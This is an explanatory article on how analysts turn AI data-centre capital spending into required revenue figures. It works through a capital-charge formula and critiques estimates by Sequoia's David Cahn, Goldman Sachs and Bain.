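# What AI capital spending implies about required revenue, adoption and transformative AI

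## How required revenue is calculated from capital spending

Required revenue is the sales an investment needs to meet a stated financial test, such as paying back its cost or earning 10% a year. Analysts at banks, consultancies and investment firms calculate it for the data centres that train and run AI, because companies must spend the money before most of the sales come, if they come at all. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of spending by the four largest spenders, reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026.

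Some people take a large required revenue figure as a sign of a bubble. Others take it as a sign that the companies expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most human work. Both interpretations rest on a few lines of uncontroversial arithmetic, and the problems come from the inputs people choose.

### The finance terms

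Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years. For AI, these assets are chips, the servers around them, buildings and power equipment. The baseline forecast in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) is $765 billion of AI capex in 2026, with $494 billion for computing hardware, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. Companies that run very large data centres are called hyperscalers. The term usually covers the four companies above and Oracle, though lists vary.

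Accountants charge the price of a server against profit over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it, and each year's charge is called depreciation. A server that costs $100,000 and lasts five years adds $20,000 of depreciation a year. In the third quarter of 2026, according to company remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. These are the lives used in the accounts, and analysts disagree about how long a chip actually earns money.

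Calculations of required revenue start from the cash spent. Companies record depreciation over the years after they spend the cash, so reported profit can hold steady while cash falls. Alphabet's free cash flow (what remains after operating costs and capex) was minus $9.1 billion in that same quarter.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what a company sells. If a chatbot company takes in $100 and pays $50 for the computing needed to answer its customers, with no other direct costs, its gross margin is 50%.

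The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce the value of future money to compare it with money today. At 10%, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. In these calculations, the discount rate is also the return investors require, which is higher for riskier projects. Return on invested capital (ROIC) is an accounting measure of return, calculated as one year's after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested.

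### From spending to revenue in three steps

Suppose a company spends K on a data centre that works for n years and is then worth nothing, and its investors want a return of r a year. The first step finds the capital charge, a level yearly sum that repays K and pays the return on whatever the company still owes:

Capital charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Payments on an ordinary repayment mortgage follow the same formula. A payment of C made after t years is worth C / (1 + r)^t today, so n yearly payments are together worth C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. Setting this equal to K and solving for C gives the formula. When r is zero, the charge is K / n, the same as depreciation in equal yearly amounts.

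A data centre also needs electricity, staff and repairs, so the second step adds them:

Provider revenue = capital charge + operating cost

This is what the owner of the data centre must collect for computing. Often the buyer of that computing is another company, such as OpenAI, which turns it into a product and has to pay researchers and salespeople out of the same sales. Hence the third step:

End-customer revenue = provider revenue / share of end-customer revenue spent on computing

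If computing is the AI company's only direct cost, the share of its revenue spent on computing equals one minus its gross margin. This step still applies when one firm both owns the servers and sells the product, as Google does with its Gemini models, even though the firm doesn't bill itself for the computing.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, lasts five years and needs $2 billion a year to operate, and half of what end customers pay goes toward computing costs. At a required return of 10%, the capital charge is about $26.4 billion a year. The table shows the calculation in billions of dollars.

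| Year | Owed at start | Return at 10% | Capital repaid | Owed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 | 83.6 |
| 2 | 83.6 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 45.8 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 4.6 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 24.0 | 2.4 | 24.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the $2 billion of operating cost gives provider revenue of $28.4 billion, and dividing that by 0.5 gives end-customer revenue of about $57 billion a year. If investors wanted only their money back, the capital charge would fall to $20 billion and end-customer revenue to $44 billion. The return on capital therefore accounts for about $13 billion a year of what customers must pay.

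Other inputs change the answer more. End customers must pay $84 billion a year if the useful life is three years instead of five, and $50 billion if it is six. If AI companies spent only a quarter of their revenue on computing, the figure would be $114 billion. Two analysts who agree on everything inside the data centre will publish numbers that differ by a factor of two in this example if one stops at the second step and the other goes on to the third.

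A "10% return" can mean a 10% discount rate or a 10% return on invested capital (ROIC), and the two require different revenue. Subtracting $2 billion of operating cost and $20 billion of depreciation from annual provider revenue of $28.4 billion leaves an operating profit of $6.4 billion. That is 6.4% of the original $100 billion before tax, and about 5% after tax at a 21% rate. The project still earns 10% in the discount-rate sense, because the owner recovers some of the capital each year and so has less invested. A 10% ROIC on the original cost, even before tax, would require $32 billion a year in provider revenue and $64 billion in end-customer spending. End customers would therefore have to pay about $7 billion a year more than under the discount-rate definition.

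The example also simplifies by assuming that everything the $100 billion buys wears out in five years. Alphabet's accounts suggest that about a third of the money buys things that last much longer. If $65 billion went into equipment with a five-year life and $35 billion into buildings with a life of, say, 20 years, the capital charge would fall from $26.4 billion to $21.3 billion, and end-customer revenue would fall to $47 billion. The example also assumes that revenue starts in the first year. If construction took a year before the first sale, investors would want a 10% return for that year, which would raise the original capital charge from $26.4 billion to about $29 billion.

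### Yearly, lifetime and cumulative figures

The $57 billion in the example is yearly revenue. Over five years it adds up to $284 billion, the lifetime revenue that one year's capex must bring in. Both numbers correctly answer "how much revenue does $100 billion of capex need?", and press reports often give one where the reader expects the other.

Yearly and lifetime revenue requirements are easy to confuse partly because they can be the same number. Suppose the company spends $100 billion every year. By the fifth year it has five data centres running, each of which needs $57 billion a year, so the company needs $284 billion that year, the same amount a single data centre needs over its lifetime. The two figures match only if spending stays level. If capex had doubled every year to reach $100 billion in the fifth year, the older data centres would be smaller and the company would need about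 $110 billion that year, while the newest data centre would still need $284 billion over its lifetime. Recent capex growth is closer to doubling than to staying level. Vanguard, the fund manager, charts hyperscaler capex of $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

Spending totals have the same problem. JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion of AI capex, which Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?*, is a cumulative figure through 2030, while the $7.6 trillion in Goldman Sachs' baseline covers 2026 to 2031. Goldman has also used $1.8 trillion for two different quantities. In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gave that figure for all AI investment since 2022. In November, the bank forecast the same amount for 2027 alone, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Other figures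 are annualised rates, which scale one period's spending up to a year. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects spending on AI-related hardware and intellectual property to reach an annualised rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, which is different from spending $1.4 trillion during the year.

The mix-up is most misleading when a yearly revenue figure appears next to a capex total. *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Goldman strategists expect the five big US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. The strategists say these companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even. That would come to $1.5 trillion over five years, but a quick reader could compare the $300 billion with the 2027 spending and conclude that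 revenue would cover only a quarter of the cost.

### Which spending to count

The formula is linear in K, so under the example's assumptions each extra $100 billion of capex adds $57 billion a year to what end customers must pay. The analyst's choice of capex total therefore matters a good deal.

The companies' own figures are the most reliable. For 2026 Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together the four spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, but its $170 billion figure is for the calendar year (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

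Forecasts of capital spending have mostly been too low. In December 2025, the Wall Street consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2026 was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The bank noted that consensus had implied growth of roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. A required-revenue estimate from even a year ago may therefore be too low because it uses too low a value for K.

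In early November, the investment bank Jefferies put the consensus forecast for the four companies' 2027 capital spending at $1.04 trillion, as 金融界 reported in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Other forecasts are higher, partly because they cover more companies. The forecast in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) comes from a study of hyperscalers that includes cash-flow projections for the six largest. The research firm TrendForce's forecast, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, covers nine companies, adding Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the four.

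| Spending counted | 2026 | 2027 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion (company forecasts) | $1.04 trillion (consensus) | Fitzgerald; 金融界 |
| Hyperscalers, consensus | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion | Vanguard |
| Five US hyperscalers, Goldman strategists | – | $1.2 trillion | 东方财富网 |
| Hyperscalers, rating agency's forecast | – | over $1.3 trillion | S&P Global Ratings |
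| Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Telecompaper |
| All AI investment worldwide, Goldman | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | EconoTimes |

Leases complicate all of these. Under a finance lease, a company rents an asset on terms so close to ownership that its accounts treat the asset as a purchase on credit. Only some capex totals include such leases. A FactSet estimate from July of nearly $800 billion for 2026 includes them, along with customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Other arrangements stay out of the tenant's capex for years. For example, Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying to lease the finished buildings in 2028 and 2029. Most of that $41 billion is someone else's capex. To calculate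 required revenue, an analyst can count the building in K as the developer's investment or in operating cost as the tenant's rent, but not both.

Hyperscaler capex includes spending on things other than AI. At Amazon, only $51.1 billion of the third quarter's $78.7 billion was for AWS, its cloud division. The totals also exclude spending by private AI companies and most firms outside the United States. In August 2026, Joseph Briggs, co-head of the global economics team at Goldman Sachs, tried to correct for both problems.

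Briggs starts with the consensus forecast of $794 billion in 2026 capex for the US hyperscalers and subtracts what they spent in 2022, because Goldman's equity analysts think nearly all the increase since then has gone into AI. He then adds capex above the 2022 level for other listed US companies in Goldman's baskets of AI stocks and for AI-exposed companies abroad. For the main private companies, he relies on media reports and counts all their capex as AI investment. He leaves out finance leases where he can, since the hardware behind them may already be counted in another company's capex. The total is about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide. He estimates that $581 billion of this is in the United States, based on the announced locations of projects, mainly those of the US hyperscalers. The $794 billion figure therefore understates global AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates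 the US portion by about the same amount.

The changes behind that first gap of $200 billion are larger than the gap itself. Vanguard's chart puts hyperscaler capex at $159 billion in 2022. If its list of companies is close to Briggs's, subtracting that figure leaves about $635 billion, so more than a third of his $1 trillion must come from companies outside the hyperscaler count. His evidence is thinnest for those companies.

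The subtraction is also open to question because it assumes that without AI the hyperscalers would still be spending what they spent in 2022. If their ordinary capex had grown by 10% a year instead, it would have reached about $233 billion by 2026, and the AI part would be $74 billion smaller. Briggs grants that some of his assumptions are hard to verify and that some leases may still be counted twice. He ran two cross-checks. One compares the gross profits of companies that supply or otherwise gain from the build-out with what analysts had projected for them in 2022, and the other uses official investment statistics and trade data. Both gave around $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States. The profit check partly addresses the concern about ordinary growth, because projections made in 2022 would have included some of it.

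If the $100 billion example is scaled up to these totals, end customers would have to pay about $451 billion a year for the equipment bought in 2026 with K at $794 billion, $568 billion with the global $1 trillion, and $330 billion with the American $581 billion. A global K has to be compared with worldwide AI revenue, including that of Chinese firms. The American K does not correspond to what Americans pay, since a data centre in Virginia can serve customers in Europe.

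K excludes spending on software, reorganised workflows and other intangibles. Goldman economists estimate that this spending is increasing alongside hardware spending and is about as large, according to Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say*. Data centre owners do not have to recover that money, so it does not belong in the capital charge. It still affects AI sales, because a business that has to pay to reorganise its work around AI will pay less for the AI itself.

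## David Cahn's calculation from chip sales

One way to find K is to use hyperscaler budgets. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, instead starts from the data-centre sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he asked who would end up paying for all those chips. He has updated the calculation three times since, most recently in July 2026 in *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn 2026), where he called it "napkin math".

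Cahn takes Nvidia's data centre revenue as a yearly rate and doubles it to estimate K, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result to get from provider revenue to end-customer revenue, because the company selling the AI product spends only half its revenue on computing.

| Edition | Nvidia's yearly rate | After first doubling | After second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
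| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The second row comes from Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, and TechSpot reports the $150 billion that essay started from. The third row comes from Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. The $375 billion in the last row is $1.5 trillion divided by four.

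Cahn's multiplier has stayed at four, so all the growth in his answer comes from Nvidia's sales. He uses forecasts of those sales for the end of the year, which raises his answer when sales are growing fast. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* reports that Nvidia sold about $19 billion of data centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) in the first quarter of its 2025 financial year. At that rate, annual sales would be $76 billion, and Cahn's June 2024 answer would have been about $300 billion. His forecasts were reasonable, though. In 2025 he assumed that Nvidia's sales would reach $210 billion a year by December, and its later accounts imply that they were already at an annual rate of about $205 billion in the quarter to October.

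The July 2026 figure is out of date. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, or about $430 billion a year, which makes the requirement $1.7 trillion. Cahn's method would use the next quarter, for which Nvidia forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion. If data centres keep the 93% share of revenue reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), they will bring in about $121 billion. That quarter has 14 weeks, one more than usual, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Scaling it to 52 weeks gives $449 billion a year and a requirement of $1.8 trillion.

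### What each doubling covers

Cahn has kept the same multipliers but changed what they represent. In 2023 the first doubling was for electricity. He wrote that for every dollar spent on a GPU, roughly another dollar must be spent on energy to run it. That can't be right as stated, because a chip that draws one kilowatt continuously for five years uses about 44,000 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $4,400, while Nvidia's leading AI chips sold for tens of thousands of dollars.

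Cahn replied to commenters' objections in a footnote to his 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital. He explained that he had "summarized" all the other costs as energy, and that Nvidia's presentation to analysts in October 2023 also put them at half. The essay describes chips as half of the total cost of ownership, with energy, buildings and backup generators in the other half. In 2026 he used the first doubling to represent total data centre capex, "including non-chip expenses". Electricity is an operating cost, so the 2026 definition excludes it from the first doubling, and it has to be paid for out of the second.

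Some readers thought the first doubling was too large. One commenter at Tom's Hardware suggested that chips had become so expensive that everything else might add only 25% to their price. That would cut the 2024 figure from $600 billion to $375 billion if the second doubling stayed the same. Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2026 offers a partial check, since its total AI capex is about 1.55 times its spending on computing hardware. But that hardware includes other companies' chips, so the multiplier on Nvidia's sales alone has to be higher than 1.55.

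The second doubling has changed more. In 2023 Cahn assigned the 50% margin to the end user of the GPU, such as Starbucks, Tesla or a new startup. He said this left nothing for the cloud company that owns the data centre, and that the required revenue would be higher if that company was to earn a return. By 2026 the same 50% had to cover both businesses, as the margin "across the hyperscaler and the AI product company".

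Under the earlier example's assumptions, the owners of the $750 billion of data centres in the 2026 edition need about $1.06 trillion over five years. Revenue of $1.5 trillion would leave the AI companies only $436 billion, a gross margin of 29%. If they need a 50% margin, as they did in 2023, the required revenue rises to $2.1 trillion.

### The cross-check against hyperscaler capex

The 2026 essay also reaches $1.5 trillion with a second calculation that doesn't use Nvidia's figures. Cahn takes forecasts that hyperscalers' data centre capex will be about $750 billion in 2026 and doubles that amount to account for the margin.

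The $750 billion is close to the companies' own forecasts. In July, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720–745 billion, according to Fitzgerald, up from a little over $640 billion in January. But those totals cover all their capex. If Amazon's cloud division accounts for the same share of Amazon's capex all year as it did in the third quarter, about $77 billion of the total would have little to do with data centres. Doubling the rest gives about $1.3 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion from doubling the $750 billion, though adding Oracle would close some of that gap.

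The agreement between the two routes is also less reassuring than it looks, because they count different things. Of Nvidia's latest $107.6 billion in quarterly data centre revenue, secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion as sales to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion as sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Only the chip route includes that second group. The four big spenders' capex in roughly the same quarter was just over $210 billion, about 3.5 times Nvidia's hyperscale sales and well above the rule's factor of two. The excess includes warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and AI chips that Nvidia didn't make. In July, the spending by smaller buyers that the capex route omits happened to be about the same size as the excess that the chip route omits.

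Cahn expects the calculation from chip sales to increasingly underestimate the required revenue. It leaves out spending on TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and on other chips that companies design for a particular kind of computing. It also leaves out much of the recent jump in memory prices and construction costs, which raises the cost of a data centre relative to the Nvidia chips inside it. He adds that the required revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity has risen sharply for the same reasons.

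The rule may now understate the required revenue. In November, Goldman estimated worldwide AI investment at $1.1 trillion for 2026, about 2.6 times Nvidia's latest yearly rate of sales. The ratio to Nvidia's actual sales over the year must be higher, since sales were lower in the earlier quarters. Doubling $1.1 trillion for the margin gives a requirement of $2.2 trillion, compared with $1.7 trillion when calculated from chip sales.

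### Lifetime revenue that became yearly revenue

Cahn's result is a lifetime figure. He used the phrase "lifetime revenue" in 2023, and in 2026 he described the result as the "lifetime end-customer revenue requirement for a single year of CapEx".

In terms of the capital-charge formula, Cahn sets the required return at zero, so a dollar of revenue in the sixth year counts as much as one in the first, and the lifetime total doesn't depend on the useful life. Required revenue is $1.5 trillion whether the equipment lasts three years, at $500 billion a year, or six, at $250 billion a year. For $100 billion of capex, his rule gives $200 billion of required revenue, compared with $284 billion in the earlier example, which also assumed a 50% share for computing. Of the $84 billion difference, $20 billion comes from operating costs and $64 billion from the 10% return. The $1.5 trillion would therefore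 pay back the investment without a return, and an investor who wanted a normal profit would need more unless the AI companies accepted thinner margins.

Press coverage in 2024 reported the lifetime figure as a yearly one. Tom's Hardware put "$600 billion per year" in its headline. TechSpot called both the $200 billion and the $600 billion annual, but later in the same article correctly described the $200 billion as lifetime revenue. If the equipment lasts five years, treating the figure as yearly makes the requirement five times too large. The 2023 and 2024 requirements together came to $160 billion a year when spread evenly over five years. The industry would have needed $600 billion a year only after buying equipment at the 2024 rate for five years in a row.

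The $3 trillion in the 2026 essay is Cahn's total revenue requirement for everything companies have bought since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and is double his requirement for 2026 alone. The requirements in the four editions add up to $3.14 trillion. He notes that a precise total would use Nvidia's actual sales over each twelve months instead of annualised rates, which exceed actual sales when business is growing. This makes little difference to the first edition, because Nvidia's data centre revenue for that financial year was $47.5 billion, close to the $50 billion he had assumed.

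### The "hole"

In 2023 and 2024 Cahn also subtracted the revenue he thought AI might earn. The remainder was the "hole", which many people remember better than the rule.

For 2023, Cahn had one reported figure, $1 billion a year for OpenAI, and a Microsoft forecast of $10 billion from products such as Copilot. He assumed $10 billion each for Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. The total is $71 billion, which leaves $129 billion of the $200 billion unfilled, a gap he published as "$125B+". In 2024 he raised OpenAI's revenue to $3.4 billion and kept his other figures. That leaves $527 billion of the $600 billion unfilled, which he reduced to $500 billion to allow for "a few more companies".

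This subtraction compares one year of sales with a requirement that can be met over several years. At $71 billion a year, AI companies would have earned enough to cover the 2023 requirement in under three years, if that year's equipment had been all they had to pay for. The calculation does make sense if spending and sales stay level, and Cahn's wording, a hole to fill "for each year of CapEx at today's levels", suggests he meant it that way. Each year of spending then adds $200 billion to what customers must eventually pay, and each year of sales covers $71 billion of it. But neither spending nor sales stayed level, and because revenue follows construction by a year or more, the hole will look large in any year of fast growth, even if that year's spending later pays off.

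The placeholders err in the other direction. Cahn called them "dummy assumptions" and said they were extremely generous, and in the 2025 essay for Sequoia Capital he conceded that he had probably overestimated the big technology companies' AI revenue. The real shortfall in sales was therefore larger than he estimated, while his method of subtraction exaggerated what a given shortfall meant. It isn't possible to tell from the published hole which error was larger.

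Neither of the later editions gives a figure for the hole. Later in 2025, Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that the $600 billion question "seems quaint" next to plans for 100 gigawatts or more of data centres, which he thought only artificial general intelligence could justify. By July 2026 he was more hopeful about sales. He wrote that AI coding gives a clearer path to earning back the capex than existed when he began, and cited a rumour that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached $60 billion in annualised revenue. He did not say that this was enough. Evans (2026) gives an announced figure for Anthropic of $47 billion from a little earlier, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

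### The railway argument

The main rebuttal to the 2023 essay was that buying GPUs is like building railways, where the track comes first, then the trains, and eventually the towns and industries that fill them. TechSpot attributes this comparison to Cahn, but he was repeating his critics' argument. He partly agrees with it, replying in the 2024 essay that it is a good argument for building but a poor one for investing.

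He begins with pricing power. The owner of a railroad track between San Francisco and Los Angeles has something close to a monopoly, because there is room for only so many lines. GPU computing, by contrast, is sold by the hour, one provider's hour is much like another's, and new AI clouds kept entering the market. Businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, such as airlines, tend to compete prices down to the running cost. At that price, the owner of the GPUs can pay for electricity but never recovers the capital.

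In 2026, GPUs seem to be scarce instead. In *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”* (董), investors at the venture capital firm a16z say that GPU prices fell and then recovered, which they regard as almost unheard of. The firm's Martin Casado says buyers have claimed practically every GPU before it is made, and contrasts this with the unused fibre-optic cable of the internet boom. He also describes auctions lasting several days for a few thousand GPUs, and resellers asking four times the original price. The firm was announcing a fund for AI infrastructure at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but prices like these are still hard to reconcile with a glut. Cahn's point could still hold, because a shortage gives sellers pricing power only while it lasts, and he had seen one GPU shortage peak in late 2023 and ease within months.

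He also replies that railway investors often lost their money even though the railways were useful. He cites *Engines That Move Markets*, a history of technology investing, for the lesson that speculative booms destroy a lot of capital and that losers, such as canals in the railway age, are easier to pick than winners.

The AI and railway booms may now be of similar size. In July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), put AI data centre spending at about 20% of the railways' peak as a share of GDP. *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI. Capex, Gemini & DeepSeek. ARD #170* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a Brookings Institution study put the AI boom ahead of the railway boom, at least on paper. The two comparisons may not use the same measure, so they don't show a fivefold rise.

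Kedrosky and Cahn both think the railway analogy is weakest on how long the assets last, since track can serve for a century while better chips keep coming out. This matters for Cahn's rule, which sets no deadline for customers to supply the $1.5 trillion. The railway argument is fairly strong if they can take as long as they like, but if the chips earn money for only five years, most of that revenue has to come within those five years.

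Cahn argued that if revenue fell short, the losses would fall mainly on those who had paid for the data centres, but he never argued that AI would fail. An oversupply of GPUs would make computing cheap, which would help startups and the people who use their products.

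## Ratios of spending to revenue or profit at Bain and Goldman Sachs

Cahn builds his multiplier from what a data centre and an AI product cost. The consultancy Bain & Company and Ben Snider, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, instead start from a ratio that technology companies have achieved in the past, either of capex to revenue or of profit to capex. They then calculate how much revenue or profit the AI build-out would need to match it. This method requires little data and no estimate of how long a chip lasts. Its weakness is that the old ratio may not fit the new business.

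### Bain's $2 trillion

The $2 trillion comes from Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), a chapter of the firm's yearly technology report. Bain forecasts that AI could need 200 gigawatts of computing worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Building the data centres would take about $500 billion of capex a year. Bain then applies a "sustainable" ratio of capex to revenue for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing over the internet. It doesn't print the ratio, but the result implies 25%:

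Required revenue = $500 billion / 0.25 = $2 trillion a year

The 200 gigawatts are a forecast of how much computing AI will use, not of what customers will pay for. Bain bases its argument on data from the research group Epoch AI, in which the computing used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year while chip efficiency doubles every two years. If those two rates alone determined electricity use, it would rise more than 300-fold in five years. Bain must therefore have assumed much slower growth somewhere, but the chapter doesn't show where.

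Bain lists four things that could change the trend: unaffordable economics, better algorithms, technological breakthroughs and supply shortages. So it presents the $2 trillion as a reason the spending might never happen.

The spending happened anyway, and sooner than forecast. When Asianet Newsable reported Bain's estimate, it cited a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the biggest technology companies would spend more than $500 billion a year on AI by early next decade. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows total hyperscaler capex passing that level in 2026, four years before Bain's date. Goldman's figure for worldwide AI investment alone in 2026 is $1.1 trillion, more than double Bain's figure for 2030.

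### Whether a cloud provider's ratio suits AI

Bain's calculation doesn't state a discount rate or useful life, but its 25% ratio of capital spending to revenue implicitly assumes both, and the same ratio can correspond to very different returns. Suppose a cloud provider spends $100 million on equipment every year and has $400 million of revenue. Because its spending is level, its yearly depreciation is also $100 million, however long the equipment lasts. That leaves $300 million for electricity, engineers, sales staff and profit. If the profit is $100 million and the equipment lasts five years, the provider has about $250 million invested on average and earns 40% a year on it. If the equipment lasts ten years, it has about $500 million invested and earns 20%.

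The opening $100 billion example gives a very different ratio. With five such data centres running, the company needs $142 billion a year in provider revenue, so its yearly capex is 70% of provider revenue and 35% of what end customers pay. At those ratios, $500 billion of yearly capex requires $710 billion of provider revenue, or $1.4 trillion from end customers, for investors to still earn a 10% return.

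Established cloud companies sell databases, security software and support as well as computing power, which probably explains much of the gap between $710 billion and $2 trillion. These additional products carry large staff costs and good profits. A firm that mainly rents out GPUs by the hour sells less of them, so capex takes up more of its revenue. The 25% ratio therefore overstates the revenue such a firm needs, perhaps by a lot. At 40%, the required revenue would be $1.25 trillion.

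Bain's figure could also be too low. The ratio describes cloud providers, so the $2 trillion is most naturally read as provider revenue. If all of it came from AI companies that spend half their sales on computing, end customers would have to pay $4 trillion. Bain doesn't separate cloud providers' revenue from AI companies' revenue.

Like Cahn's "hole", Bain's requirement looks too large when capex is growing fast. Bain's ratio gives required revenue of $3.1 trillion in 2026 for the $777 billion of capex that Vanguard charts for that year. The ratio makes more sense once capex has levelled off. Vanguard's consensus forecasts show capex levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, but analysts have wrongly predicted a slowdown before.

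### The $800 billion gap

Bain next considers where the $2 trillion could come from. It supposes that companies move all their on-premises computing to the cloud, use AI to save about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and R&D, and put all the savings into data centres. The amounts below come from Crawford, Hoecker and Aulanier (2025), in *Technology Report 2025*, the report that contains the chapter.

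| Source of money | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Moving all on-premise IT to the cloud | about 430 |
| Saving 20% on sales, marketing and customer support | about 510 |
| Saving 20% on R&D | about 270 |
| Remaining gap | about 800 |

Bain mistakenly describes the companies as reinvesting their savings in "capital spending on new data centers". Capital spending is only $500 billion a year, so $1.2 trillion would cover it more than twice. The comparison with $2 trillion works only if the companies spend the money as customers of cloud providers.

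Companies could well move their on-premise budgets to the cloud, since they have been shifting work there for years. But that money currently pays for payroll systems, email and databases, and a cloud provider that takes over the work has to buy ordinary servers to do it. At Bain's ratio of capex to revenue, $430 billion of revenue corresponds to about $108 billion of capex. After buying those servers, providers would have little of the money left for AI data centres.

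The savings are more doubtful. Suppose AI cuts a company's $100 million spending on sales and support by $20 million. If the company pays all $20 million to its AI supplier, it gains nothing for the trouble of reorganising. It will want to keep much of the saving as profit, and competition may force it to pass some on to customers in lower prices. If companies spent half the savings on AI, the identified funding would fall from $1.2 trillion to $820 billion and the gap would grow to almost $1.2 trillion. If they spent a quarter, the gap would be about $1.4 trillion.

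The assumption that every company saves 20% is also optimistic. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), the press release for the report, describes most companies as stuck in experimentation and content with modest productivity gains. The chapter calls the reinvestment "aggressive", so Bain seems to have intended it as a generous upper limit.

Bain's three sources also leave out consumers, who bring in revenue through chatbot subscriptions and advertising. It is also unclear whose savings Bain counts, since the chapter refers to "companies" and the press release to "companies in the US". If the $1.2 trillion comes only from the US, the rest of the world could fill part of the gap, because the $2 trillion is a worldwide requirement.

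The press release also calls the $2 trillion "new revenue", but a capex-to-revenue ratio compares a cloud provider's spending with all its sales, including those it already has. The whole $2 trillion would have to be new only if the $500 billion were in addition to everything providers already spend.

On Bain's inputs, the $800 billion is the extra revenue cloud providers would need to keep capex at 25% of sales, not a loss. With revenue of $1.2 trillion, they would spend about 42% of sales on capex. They would be less profitable than cloud companies have been, but under the assumptions of the $100 billion example they would need only $710 billion in revenue to earn 10%. The 2025 gap therefore depends heavily on Bain's choice of ratio.

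### The $6 trillion in Bain's 2026 report

In October 2026, a much larger estimate of $6 trillion in annual AI revenue was circulating. Cooter (2026), in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, credits it to Bain. It first appeared in Quinn (2026), *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, a chapter of Bain's next technology report, published on September 29. Bain used the same calculation as the year before. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, explains that Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capex is about 25% of industry revenue, which implies $6 trillion in revenue.

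| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the estimate | 2030 | 2031 |
| Yearly capex | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| What the capex buys | New data centres | New data centres, and upgrades to installed equipment |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 25% (implied) | 25% |
| Required revenue per year | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Revenue or funding identified | $1.2 trillion | $1.2–1.8 trillion |
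| Gap | $800 billion | $4.2 trillion |

The $6 trillion calculation uses spending in 2031, so Cooter and Dina aren't quite right to present the figure as what AI must earn to pay for today's data centres. If chips last five years, those bought in 2026 will be finished by 2031, and their owners will already know whether they got their money back.

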